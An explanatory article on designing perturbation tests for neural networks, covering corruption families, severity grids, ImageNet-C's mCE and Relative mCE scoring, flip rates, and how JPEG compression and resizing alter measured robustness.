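# Designing perturbation families and severity levels for empirical robustness testing

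## What a perturbation test is and which choices it involves

A perturbation test measures how often a neural network still gives the right answer after a tester has altered its inputs. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on a test set, which is a collection of labelled examples not used in training. Each label is the answer that people accept as correct. Test sets mostly resemble the training data, but a network in use also receives inputs such as photographs taken in fog and questions with typing errors, and its accuracy on these can be much lower. Collecting and labelling thousands of real fog photographs is slow, so testers use a computer to add fog to images whose labels they already know.

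A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the correct answer the same, or change it in a known way. For example, darkening a photo of a van doesn't change the correct label. If the task is to draw a box around each vehicle, shifting the image 20 pixels to the right moves the correct boxes by the same amount. A corruption is a perturbation that degrades an image but isn't chosen to fool a particular model.

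### One photograph through a test

A tester might start with a photograph of a white van and an image classifier, a network that picks one label from a fixed list. The tester chooses brightness as the transformation and implements it by adding a constant to every pixel value. In an ordinary image file, these values run from 0 to 255. If the constant is 60, a value of 90 on the road becomes 150. A value of 210 on the side of the van would become 270, which is outside the range, so the program sets it to 255. Every part of the van that was brighter than 195 is now pure white, and the lettering on the door may have vanished.

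The tester then checks whether the label still holds for the perturbed image. Here it does, since a person would still see a van. After this check, the tester gives the image to the classifier and records a correct answer if the output is "van" or an error if it is "refrigerator".

One photograph gives only one yes or no, so the tester repeats the procedure with the same constant on the whole test set. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing networks under several perturbations, defines the robustness score of a test as the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose the classifier has a clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered images) of 82%, and scores 81, 79, 74, 66 and 55% at five increasing strengths of brightening. The plain average is 71%. Another network that scored 71% at every strength would have the same average, but it would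 be worse in mild conditions and better in harsh ones.

### Accuracy and prediction consistency

Another way to score the altered images is prediction consistency, the share of inputs on which the network gives the same answer before and after the perturbation, right or wrong. If the classifier calls the van a refrigerator in both the original photograph and the brightened one, the second answer counts as an error for accuracy but a success for consistency. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three photographs, each altered in brightness to two different degrees. The classifier is right on one of the three originals and two of the six altered versions, so its accuracy is 33% on both sets, but it keeps its original answer on five of the six altered versions, a consistency of 83%.

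Consistency measures whether a network's prediction stays the same under perturbation. It needs no labels, so a tester can measure it on a week of raw camera footage, but a network that predicts "van" for every input scores 100%. Papers sometimes confuse consistency with accuracy under perturbation. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robustness to random perturbations, gives a formula that compares the network's prediction with the true label, then describes the result as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. The two measures agree only for inputs that the network classified correctly before perturbation.

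### Families and severity levels

Testers group perturbations into families.

| Family | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, a random amount added to each pixel | Photographs in low light |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A camera out of focus |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window |
| Digital | JPEG compression | Saving a picture in a format that discards detail |
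| Geometric | Rotation by 10 degrees | A tilted camera |
| Semantic | The same van against a different background | Ordinary variety in the world |
| Text | A misspelt word | Hurried typing |

The first four families come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The borders between families are partly a matter of convention. For example, their digital family includes elastic transformation, which stretches or contracts small regions of an image and could also count as geometric. The term "semantic" is even looser. Arif and colleagues use it for any change that is meaningful to people, including blur and brightness, while others reserve it for changes in what the picture shows. For text, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, distinguish changes to characters, words and sentences, such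 as typing errors, substitutions and shifts of style.

Testers grade each perturbation in a family by strength, using numbered steps called severity levels. The severity grid is the set of parameter values for those levels. For a detector of objects in street scenes, Arif and colleagues set brightness to 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and contrast to 1.2, 1.6, 2.1, 2.5 and 3.0. For text, they count edits, so level 3 means three edits to a sentence. Level 3 therefore means 60 for brightness, 2.1 for contrast and three edits for text, and sharing a level does not make these perturbations equally hard for a person or a network.

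*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses a continuous version of the same technique. A severity map turns a number between 0 and 1 into a parameter for each perturbation. At 0 the perturbation has no effect. The effect at 1 is a modelling choice made separately for each perturbation.

### The average case and the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption robustness of a classifier *f* as

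$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its label, and *D* is the distribution that the test images come from. *C* is a set of corruption functions and *c* is one of them, so *c*(*x*) is the corrupted image. The inner probability is the accuracy under one corruption, and the outer expectation averages those accuracies over the set, which gives the average-case robustness.

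To weight the average, Hendrycks and Dietterich pair the set of corruptions with a quantity P<sub>C</sub>(*c*) that approximates how often corruption *c* occurs in the real world. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021) includes this frequency in the formula. For a finite list of corruptions, the average is then the sum of the accuracies, each multiplied by the frequency of its corruption.

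Testers rarely know how often each corruption occurs, so they usually give every corruption the same weight. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025), for example, reports robustness as the average accuracy over 19 corruptions at five severities. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) object in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* that the common metrics "assume equal likelihood and weighting", although natural conditions differ widely in how often they occur and how much harm they do. A rare condition that causes crashes may deserve more weight than its frequency alone would give it.

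A worst-case robustness test searches for any setting at which the network fails, rather than averaging over settings. The tester sets a limit, such as brightness changes from −60 to +60, and an image counts as correct only if the network answers correctly at every setting within it. Suppose the network recognises the van in a photograph at 118 of the 121 whole-number settings. The photograph contributes 0.975 to the average-case score, with equal weights, but 0 to the worst-case score.

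For rotation, a tester can try a fine grid of angles. When every pixel may change separately, there are too many possibilities to try, so testers use an algorithm that looks for the change that most increases the network's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. The algorithm can miss a harmful change, so the worst-case score it produces may be too high but cannot be too low. Whether to use a worst-case score depends on where the perturbations come from. An attacker will look for the settings that make the network fail, but changes caused by weather are not chosen for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues add that many applications only need to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable threshold.

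### The choices behind a score

Every perturbation test involves eight choices, stated or not: which families to include, what range each parameter covers, how many severity levels to use and how to space them, how to check validity, whether to sample perturbations or search for harmful ones, whether to apply them singly or together, which software to use, and how to average the results.

The choice of families limits what the test can detect, because a perturbation that nobody included cannot lower the score. Tamponi and colleagues recommend that testers first state which aspect of performance must stay stable and against what, and then narrow the list based on the use case, the data and the type of model. A hazard checklist makes this selection less arbitrary. Hu and colleagues began with 50 image transformations from two software collections and compared them with CV-HAZOP, a catalogue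 of things that can go wrong in computer vision. They kept the 45 that could lead to a hazard, dropped those that could not vary continuously, and ended with eight, one for each relevant checklist entry.

The range and spacing of the severity levels directly affect the average. In the brightness example, a tester who stopped at level 3 would report 78% instead of 71% for the same network. Levels can also be unevenly spaced. In YAMLE, a code library with an adapted version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions, the Gaussian noise settings for images 64 pixels wide are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18. The steps get smaller towards the top, and placing more levels at the strong end lowers the average.

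A perturbed input is valid if the answer the test expects is still correct for it. A square-root function can reject a negative number, but an animal classifier given a picture of a car will return the name of an animal, with no warning that the input is invalid. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a human can confidently give it some label from the task's domain. A handwritten 4 whose top has closed up into a clear 9 meets that definition, but a test that still expects "4" would mark the right answer wrong, so scoring requires the stricter condition that the expected label is still correct. Realism is a separate matter, since a digitally altered dog may look like nothing in nature and still plainly be a dog.

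Many testers assume that a perturbation doesn't change the correct label. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) states this assumption explicitly. Other testers ask people whether the label still applies, or compute an image-quality score and discard images whose score fails a cutoff. With a score, the judgement depends on the cutoff, which Arif and colleagues leave to experts in the application.

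Average-case testers must also decide how to sample. They can fix one altered copy of each image for everyone to use, or draw fresh noise on every run, which makes the score vary slightly between runs. Combining perturbations quickly increases the number of tests. Three perturbations with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 216 tests. Blurring a noisy image differs from adding noise to a blurred one, so if testers also vary the order, there are 916. Testing each perturbation alone takes only 15 tests, but the results determine the combined accuracy only if the effects are independent. If a network keeps 90% accuracy under one perturbation and 80% under another, independence predicts 72% under both, and the true figure may be quite different.

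The choice of software can change a perturbation. The program capped the value of 270 on the side of the van at 255. A program that stores the sum in eight bits without capping it would wrap the value round to 14, which is nearly black, though the output of either program could be labelled "brightness, level 3".

Averaging comes last and needs no new images. In the invented figures below, two networks have each classified the same 1,000 photographs under four corruptions. One set of weights is equal, and the other is a guess at the mix of corruptions a daytime road camera encounters.

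| Corruption | Network A correct | Network B correct | Equal weight | Daytime weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Defocus blur | 61% | 66% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Fog | 68% | 62% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Brightness | 79% | 66% | 0.25 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, network A scores 65.0% and network B scores 66.0%. With the daytime weights, the same answers to the same images give 74.2% for A and 65.6% for B. Changing the weights therefore moves A from one point behind B to more than eight points ahead.

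Equal weights can also bias a score unintentionally. If the tester adds motion blur and zoom blur to the list, and network A gets 61% on each, its equal-weight score drops to 63.7%, because blur now makes up half the test. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes this imbalance in ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of fifteen corruptions at five levels, where robustness to blurs counts for more in the average than robustness to brightness changes.

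## ImageNet-C: fifteen corruptions, five severity levels, one score

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, is a set of corrupted copies of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to every photograph at five severity levels, which makes 75 altered versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. They wanted a fixed public set so that researchers could not change the test or pick out favourable results.

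The corruptions belong to four categories. The last column of the table gives AlexNet's error rate, averaged over the five severity levels. AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 and the baseline for the ImageNet-C score. It misclassifies 43.5% of the undamaged photographs.

| Category | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | 88.6% |
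| Noise | Shot noise | Random variation because light arrives in discrete units | 89.4% |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | 92.3% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A camera out of focus | 82.0% |
| Blur | Frosted glass blur | A view through a frosted window | 82.6% |
| Blur | Motion blur | A camera moving quickly | 78.6% |
| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera moving rapidly towards the object | 79.8% |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 86.7% |
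| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7% |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | 81.9% |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | 56.5% |
| Digital | Contrast | Differences in lighting and in the object's colour | 85.3% |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | No particular cause; small regions stretch or contract | 64.6% |
| Digital | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution image | 71.8% |
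| Digital | JPEG compression | Saving in a format that discards detail | 60.7% |

Real fog differs from one photograph to the next even when it is equally thick, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could. Each image gets its own fog pattern. In YAMLE's adapted copy of the code, motion blur takes a random direction within 45 degrees of vertical, and frost is a random crop from one of five photographs of ice. Because running the code twice produces different images, the project's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, strongly recommend testing on the saved files, which are lightly compressed JPEGs, instead of recomputing the corruptions.

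A network can learn to handle a particular kind of damage by training on it, but Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other types. They wanted to measure how networks handle new kinds of damage, which people manage easily when they see a new photo filter. The first version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 test corruptions. In 2019 they discouraged it instead and asked researchers to state clearly whether they had done it. They allow other distortions, such as uniform noise, as well as random cropping and mirroring, so a network may still train on transformations that resemble the test corruptions. For tuning, they supply one spare corruption per category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the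 lens) and a change of colour saturation.

### How strong each level is

The code defines the severity grid. These are YAMLE's values for two corruptions on images wider than 64 pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Severity level | Gaussian noise: standard deviation | Brightness: amount added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

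For Gaussian noise, the program adds a random number to each colour value of each pixel, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. At level 1 the standard deviation is about 20 on the usual 0–255 scale, so roughly two thirds of the colour values shift by less than 20. At level 5 it is about 97, and nearly one in five colour values in a mid-grey area end up at 0 or 255. For brightness, the program takes the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue values, raises it by the constant for that severity level and caps it at 1, keeping the hue and saturation the same.

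Each step up in severity multiplies the noise by about 1.5, while brightness rises by equal amounts. Some corruptions also distort the image in a different way from one level to the next. YAMLE's elastic transformation, for example, moves three anchor points of the image at random and then adds local ripples. In an image 224 pixels wide, the anchor points can move by up to 22 pixels at level 1 and 45 at level 2, but by only 4 at levels 3 to 5, where the distortion is mostly ripples.

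Little is known about how Hendrycks and Dietterich picked these numbers. They write that corruptions occur at varying intensities and that theirs range from "negligible to pulverizing", but they report no target error rate for any level and no trial with human viewers. Other researchers have still used the numbers unchanged. For example, *Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-based and Event-based Single Object Localization* (2022) reuses the original code, with the same five noise values, to test networks that locate an object in an image.

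The strength of a given severity level also depends on image size. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. For images that small, YAMLE sets Gaussian noise to 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, so level 5 is weaker than level 2 for full-size images. In 2018, Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that results on such small images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

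### From error rates to mCE

Testing a network on ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates. Write $E_{s,c}^f$ for the share of images that network *f* misclassifies under corruption *c* at severity level *s*. Let $\bar{E}_c^f$ be the average of the five error rates for one corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide it by AlexNet's average on the same images, and the result is the Corruption Error, or CE:

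$$CE_c^f = \frac{\bar{E}_c^f}{\bar{E}_c^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

They write the fraction with sums over the five levels in place of averages, which gives the same number. ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, gets about 71% of the images with Gaussian noise wrong, and AlexNet gets 88.6% wrong. The CE is 71/88.6, or 80%. A CE above 100% means that the network does worse than AlexNet. The mean Corruption Error is the plain average of the fifteen:

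$$mCE^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} CE_c^f$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog hides an object more often than a change in brightness does, so a 50% error rate is good for fog but poor for brightness. They add that any baseline could be used, even an imaginary network that is always wrong, in which case mCE would be the average error.

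### What the baseline does to the weights

*Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) gives a common explanation of the division, which is that it makes the corruptions contribute roughly equal amounts to the total. That is true of AlexNet itself, whose fifteen CEs are all 100. But a mistake does not cost the same under every corruption. Putting the definition of CE into the formula for mCE gives

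$$mCE^f = \sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{1}{15\,\bar{E}_c^{\text{AlexNet}}}\,\bar{E}_c^f$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error gives the most weight to the corruptions on which AlexNet did best. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error as 0.564592 on brightness and 0.922640 on impulse noise. Cutting a network's error on brightness by one percentage point therefore lowers its mCE by 0.118 points, while the same cut on impulse noise lowers it by 0.072. If the fifteen weights are scaled to add up to 100%, brightness gets 9.1%, JPEG compression 8.5% and impulse noise 5.6%, compared with 6.7% each under equal weighting.

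Dividing by AlexNet's errors can change the order of networks on the average, even though, as *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) notes, it cannot change their order on any single corruption. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues) gives results for two variants of ResNet-50, one with an added attention module and one trained on images with speckle noise. The attention network has a slightly better mCE, 68.2 against 68.3, but the speckle network makes fewer mistakes. Multiplying their CEs by AlexNet's errors recovers the plain average error, which is about 54.1% for the attention network and 53.7% for the speckle network. The speckle network's advantage lies in the three noise corruptions, where AlexNet's errors are highest and each mistake therefore adds least to the mCE.

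One argument for this weighting is that cutting errors from 10% to 5% halves the number of failures, while cutting them from 90% to 85% hardly changes it, so a proportional measure gives more credit for the same reduction when the error rate is lower. But the proportions come from the weaknesses of one network from 2012, which are unrelated to how often drivers meet fog or how much harm a mistake would do.

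### The 2019 results and Relative mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested seven networks trained only on uncorrupted ImageNet photographs. "BN" stands for batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
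| VGG-19+BN | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

The ranking of two networks can depend on which corruptions a benchmark includes. ResNet-18 has CEs of 78, 90, 80 and 85 on contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression, an average of 83.25. VGG-19+BN has 74, 94, 85 and 83, an average of 84.0. A benchmark of only these four digital corruptions would therefore rank ResNet-18 as more robust. Averaged over all fifteen corruptions, ResNet-18 is worse, at 84.7 against 81.6, because VGG-19+BN has the lower CE on twelve of them. The largest gap in its favor is on fog, at 69 against 78.

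The mCE column improves from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but so does the clean error. A network that classifies more undamaged photographs correctly will usually classify more damaged ones correctly too, even if it is just as sensitive to damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second score from the errors that corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

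Relative mCE is the average over the fifteen corruptions. The published formula has no brackets inside the sums, so it could be read as subtracting the clean error from the total only once. Hendrycks and Dietterich's results show that it is subtracted at every severity level. For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, this gives (70.9 − 23.9)/(88.6 − 43.5), or 104%, which matches their table. Subtracting once would give 83%.

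ResNet-50 did not improve on AlexNet in Relative mCE. Averaged over all the corruptions, AlexNet's error rises 35 points, from 43.5% to about 79%, and ResNet-50's rises 37 points, from 23.9% to about 61%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had "barely changed" from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better general accuracy explained most of the gain in mCE. This finding covers only those networks. In the same paper, ResNeXt-101, a larger and newer design, did better, with an mCE of 62.2 and a Relative mCE of 80.1.

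Relative mCE favors networks with poor clean accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues include an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which learned from images altered to fool it. It gets 46.2% of clean photographs wrong, more than AlexNet, and its mCE is 94.0. It makes more errors than the ordinary ResNet-50 on thirteen of the fifteen corruptions. Yet its Relative mCE, calculated from the published CEs, is about 76, far better than the ordinary network's 105.0. Relative mCE helps separate sensitivity to corruption from general accuracy, but choosing the better network also requires the clean error and the mCE. Relative mCE also weights the corruptions less evenly, counting an extra percentage point of error on brightness about 3.8 times as much as one on impulse noise, compared with 1.6 times in mCE.

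Scores fell quickly after the benchmark's release. Hendrycks and colleagues lowered ResNet-50's score from 76.7 to 53.6 by training it on images with heavy and varied distortions, and ResNeXt-101 reached 44.5 with the same treatment. Comparisons between such results need care even when the architecture is the same, because baseline scores can differ. The method Patch Uniform, for example, lowered the score of its developers' own ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 74.3, an improvement of 6.3 points. Comparing the 74.3 on the project's leaderboard, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, with the standard ResNet-50's 76.7 would suggest an improvement of only 2.4 points.

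Hendrycks and colleagues also checked the simulated blurs against real blurry photographs. The networks ranked similarly on both, which supports using the simulations to rank networks. The size of the improvement matched less closely. The training that cut ResNet-50's average error on simulated blur from 65% to 45% cut its error on real blur from 58.7% to 51.7%.

### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

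In the same paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-P, which measures prediction consistency. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames made from one photograph. In a translation sequence, for example, the picture moves sideways one pixel per frame. The ten perturbations are two kinds of noise, two blurs, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs on which the network's predictions differ. Noise frames have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean first frame instead. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and averaging over the ten perturbations gives the mean flip rate, or mFR.

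ResNet-18 changed its prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time as objects grew or shrank slightly. The ranking also differs from that of ImageNet-C, since VGG-19 has a better mFR than ResNet-18 (66.9 against 72.8) but a worse mCE.

### Copies of the template

Other researchers have since applied numbered severity levels to other images and tasks. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes ImageNet-C's five levels as the common pattern for such benchmarks and traces that pattern's spread to object detection, where a network must draw a box around each object and name it. The documentation of one such benchmark, *robustness benchmarking*, lists adaptations for greyscale images and images of any size, and rewritten code for motion blur and snow. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), researchers tested detection on COCO-C, a corrupted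 version of a standard detection dataset, and made corrupted versions of three datasets for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel.

Some fields need corruptions that ImageNet-C lacks. *REOBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that interpret satellite and aerial images, has five levels each for cloud cover, haze and missing stripes of data, alongside noise, blur and compression. MedMNIST-C is a corruption benchmark for medical images. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested four networks on seven medical datasets, using five corruptions at three levels. They ranked the networks on each dataset and averaged the ranks, and they also computed retention, the share of clean performance kept under corruption. ABMIL had the highest retention, 96%, but its clean score was weaker on most datasets. ZACH-ViT retained 92% and had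 the best average rank. Retention and average rank thus favored different networks, as Relative mCE and mCE can.

*COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) adapts ImageNet-C's design to camouflaged object detection, the task of outlining an animal or object that blends into its background. It applies eight corruptions at five levels to 2,026 images and reports the drop in Dice, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one. Its levels are much milder than the ImageNet-C levels with the same numbers. The strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 40 on the 0–255 scale, between ImageNet-C's levels 2 and 3. The strongest JPEG setting is quality 20, between ImageNet-C's levels 1 and 2, which are 25 and 18.

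Sayem's study also departs from the rule about training. It trained its new network, RobustCODLite, on the same eight corruption types used in the test, at levels 1 to 4, but did not retrain the other three networks. RobustCODLite kept 92.3% of its clean Dice score, and the best of the others kept 87.7%. Without the corrupted training images, RobustCODLite kept 86.5%. Most of its advantage therefore comes from training on the test corruptions, and the comparison is weak evidence of how it would handle a ninth type.

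### How researchers score ImageNet-C now

mCE is still in use in 2026, but the baseline and the list of corruptions vary. *Suppress and Diversify* reports it for ImageNet-C and three other corrupted versions of ImageNet. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* computes it on CIFAR-10-C with all 19 corruptions, including the four extra ones, and a ResNet-18 baseline. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the formula to 49 corruptions for models that answer questions about images, with a different baseline again. Its best result on one question set, 62.9%, is close to ResNeXt-101's 62.2, but the two scores come from different tasks and baselines.

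A strong baseline can also give ordinary networks an alarmingly high mCE. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, divides each network's errors by those of VGG16-BN. A small network, MnasNet, reads more than 97% of the clean characters correctly but has an mCE of 1.85, or 185%. It makes about 1.85 times as many errors as VGG16-BN under corruption, but the score doesn't show whether it misreads 4% of the characters or 40%.

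Many recent papers score ImageNet-C without a baseline. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the plain average accuracy over the 15 corruptions, which is 25.7% for CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. Converting that average into an mCE requires the accuracy on each corruption, because mCE weights the corruptions differently.

The largest change concerns severity. Much current work with ImageNet-C is on test-time adaptation, in which a network keeps adjusting itself as it processes the test images. One such study, *WISE-ATTA* (2026), reports only severity level 5 and calls that "standard practice". A survey of the field, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), measures classification performance by average error at level 5 and warns against treating the results as a proxy for general performance.

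Reporting only level 5 shows test-time adaptation at its best. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at every severity level. Without adaptation, the network scores 86.9% at level 1 and 56.5% at level 5. With the adaptation method TENT, it scores 90.9% and 81.4%. The gain is 4 points at level 1 and about 25 at level 5, so a reader who saw only the level 5 result would expect far too much improvement in mild conditions.

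*SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering a model's internal representation of images, leaves out severity level 5 because the corruption often hides the object, and an image is not a valid test if nobody can see the object in it.

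## The same corruption computed by different software

Two testers can both report a score for "Gaussian noise, severity level 5" after testing their networks on different images. In ImageNet-C, that name and level specify noise with a standard deviation of 0.38, but not how the program reads the photograph, whether it shrinks the photograph before or after adding the noise, or how it stores the result.

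In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, researchers at Google Brain measured how storing corrupted images affects accuracy. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on photographs with added Gaussian noise, then tested it on two versions of ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise. The network classified 57% of the images correctly when the researchers' program added the noise and passed the images straight to it, which testers call corrupting "in memory". It classified only 10% correctly on the files that Hendrycks and Dietterich had released for the same corruption and level. People can hardly tell the two versions apart. The network classified one picture as "space shuttle" with 99% confidence in memory and as "submarine" with 52% confidence on the released file.

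### Released files and images corrupted in memory

The released files are JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage, as Hendrycks and Dietterich note. The Google Brain researchers compared their noise-trained network with an ordinary Inception v3 on both versions. These are accuracies averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, released files | Noise-trained, released files |
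|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% | 34.3% | 38.8% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% | 34.7% | 37.7% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% | 31.1% | 32.9% |
| Frosted glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% | 19.3% | 29.8% |
| Zoom blur | 31.6% | 33.0% | 30.1% | 33.1% |

On the three noise corruptions, the ordinary network's accuracy is about 4 points lower on the released files than on images corrupted in memory, and the noise-trained network's is 27 to 29 points lower. Under Gaussian noise, training on noise appears to add 27 points of accuracy when the corruption is computed in memory, but it adds fewer than 4 on the released files.

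Compression also changed some rankings. The ordinary network beat the noise-trained one at every level of fog and contrast in memory, but trailed it at levels 1 to 3 of both on the released files. At fog level 1, it led by 67.3% to 65.1% in memory and trailed by 61.3% to 62.9% on the files. Its average lead over the five fog levels shrank from 5.9 points in memory to 0.1 on the files.

The noise-trained network had the better overall average on both versions, 52.6% against 45.0% in memory and 42.7% against 38.8% on the files. The in-memory averages aren't directly comparable with the file averages, though, because they leave out motion blur, snow and frost, for which the researchers could not install the software.

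### Why JPEG compression changes noise

JPEG compression separates brightness from colour and usually keeps only one colour value for every four pixels. It then cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to describe each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, which range from flat grey to something close to a checkerboard. The program rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is generally larger for finer patterns because people notice fine detail less.

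Pillow, a common Python image library, saves JPEGs at quality 75 by default. At that setting, the usual step for brightness is 8 for the flat pattern and 50 for the finest one. If a tester adds 3 to every pixel in a block where all pixels are 128, the strength of the flat pattern becomes 24, which is exactly three steps, so the change survives. If the tester instead adds 3 to half of the pixels and subtracts 3 from the other half, in a checkerboard, the change lies mostly in the finest pattern, which has a strength of about 20. That is less than half of 50, so it rounds to 0. The other patterns in the checkerboard are weaker and also round to 0, so the block comes back as flat grey.

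A stronger checkerboard, with changes of 8, is distorted when restored. The finest pattern has a strength of about 53, which rounds to 50, and the other patterns disappear. That pattern alone isn't a perfect checkerboard, so the restored pixels differ from grey by 12 in the middle of the block and by less than 1 in the corners. The tester added equally strong noise everywhere, but the noise in the file fades in and out every eight pixels.

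Random noise spreads about evenly over all 64 patterns, while most of a photograph's content is in the coarse ones, so the rounding damages the noise more than the picture. At severity level 5, the noise is strong enough that most of its brightness patterns survive, so the colour step probably has more effect than the rounding. The program draws separate noise for red, green and blue, and JPEG merges the specks of colour across neighbouring pixels. A network that learned to ignore independent noise in every pixel is then tested on noise whose colour is partly shared between neighbouring pixels.

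*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) measures how much JPEG compression changes the features a network extracts from an image. It uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers often use to score image generators. FID compares two sets of images by the features an Inception network extracts from them, and identical sets score 0. Photographs of faces and copies saved at JPEG quality 75 looked the same to people, but the FID between them was 21. A leading face generator of the time scored about 3 against real photographs.

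### Resizing and cropping

A classifier usually takes images of one fixed size, so testers shrink and crop photographs. Corrupting an image before shrinking it can weaken the corruption. Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise at level 3, a standard deviation of 0.18, and then halves the width and height by averaging each group of four pixels. Averaging four independent values halves the standard deviation of the noise to 0.09, which is close to the 0.08 of level 1. If the program instead keeps one pixel from each group, the noise stays at 0.18. For this kind of reason, *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) tested a network with small inputs on Tiny-ImageNet-C, whose corruptions Hendrycks and Dietterich computed for small pictures, instead of shrinking ImageNet-C images.

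Cropping affects some corruptions but not per-pixel noise. Zoom blur smears the edges of a picture more than its centre, so cropping afterwards leaves a milder blur. The contrast corruption pulls every pixel towards the picture's average colour, and cropping first can change that average.

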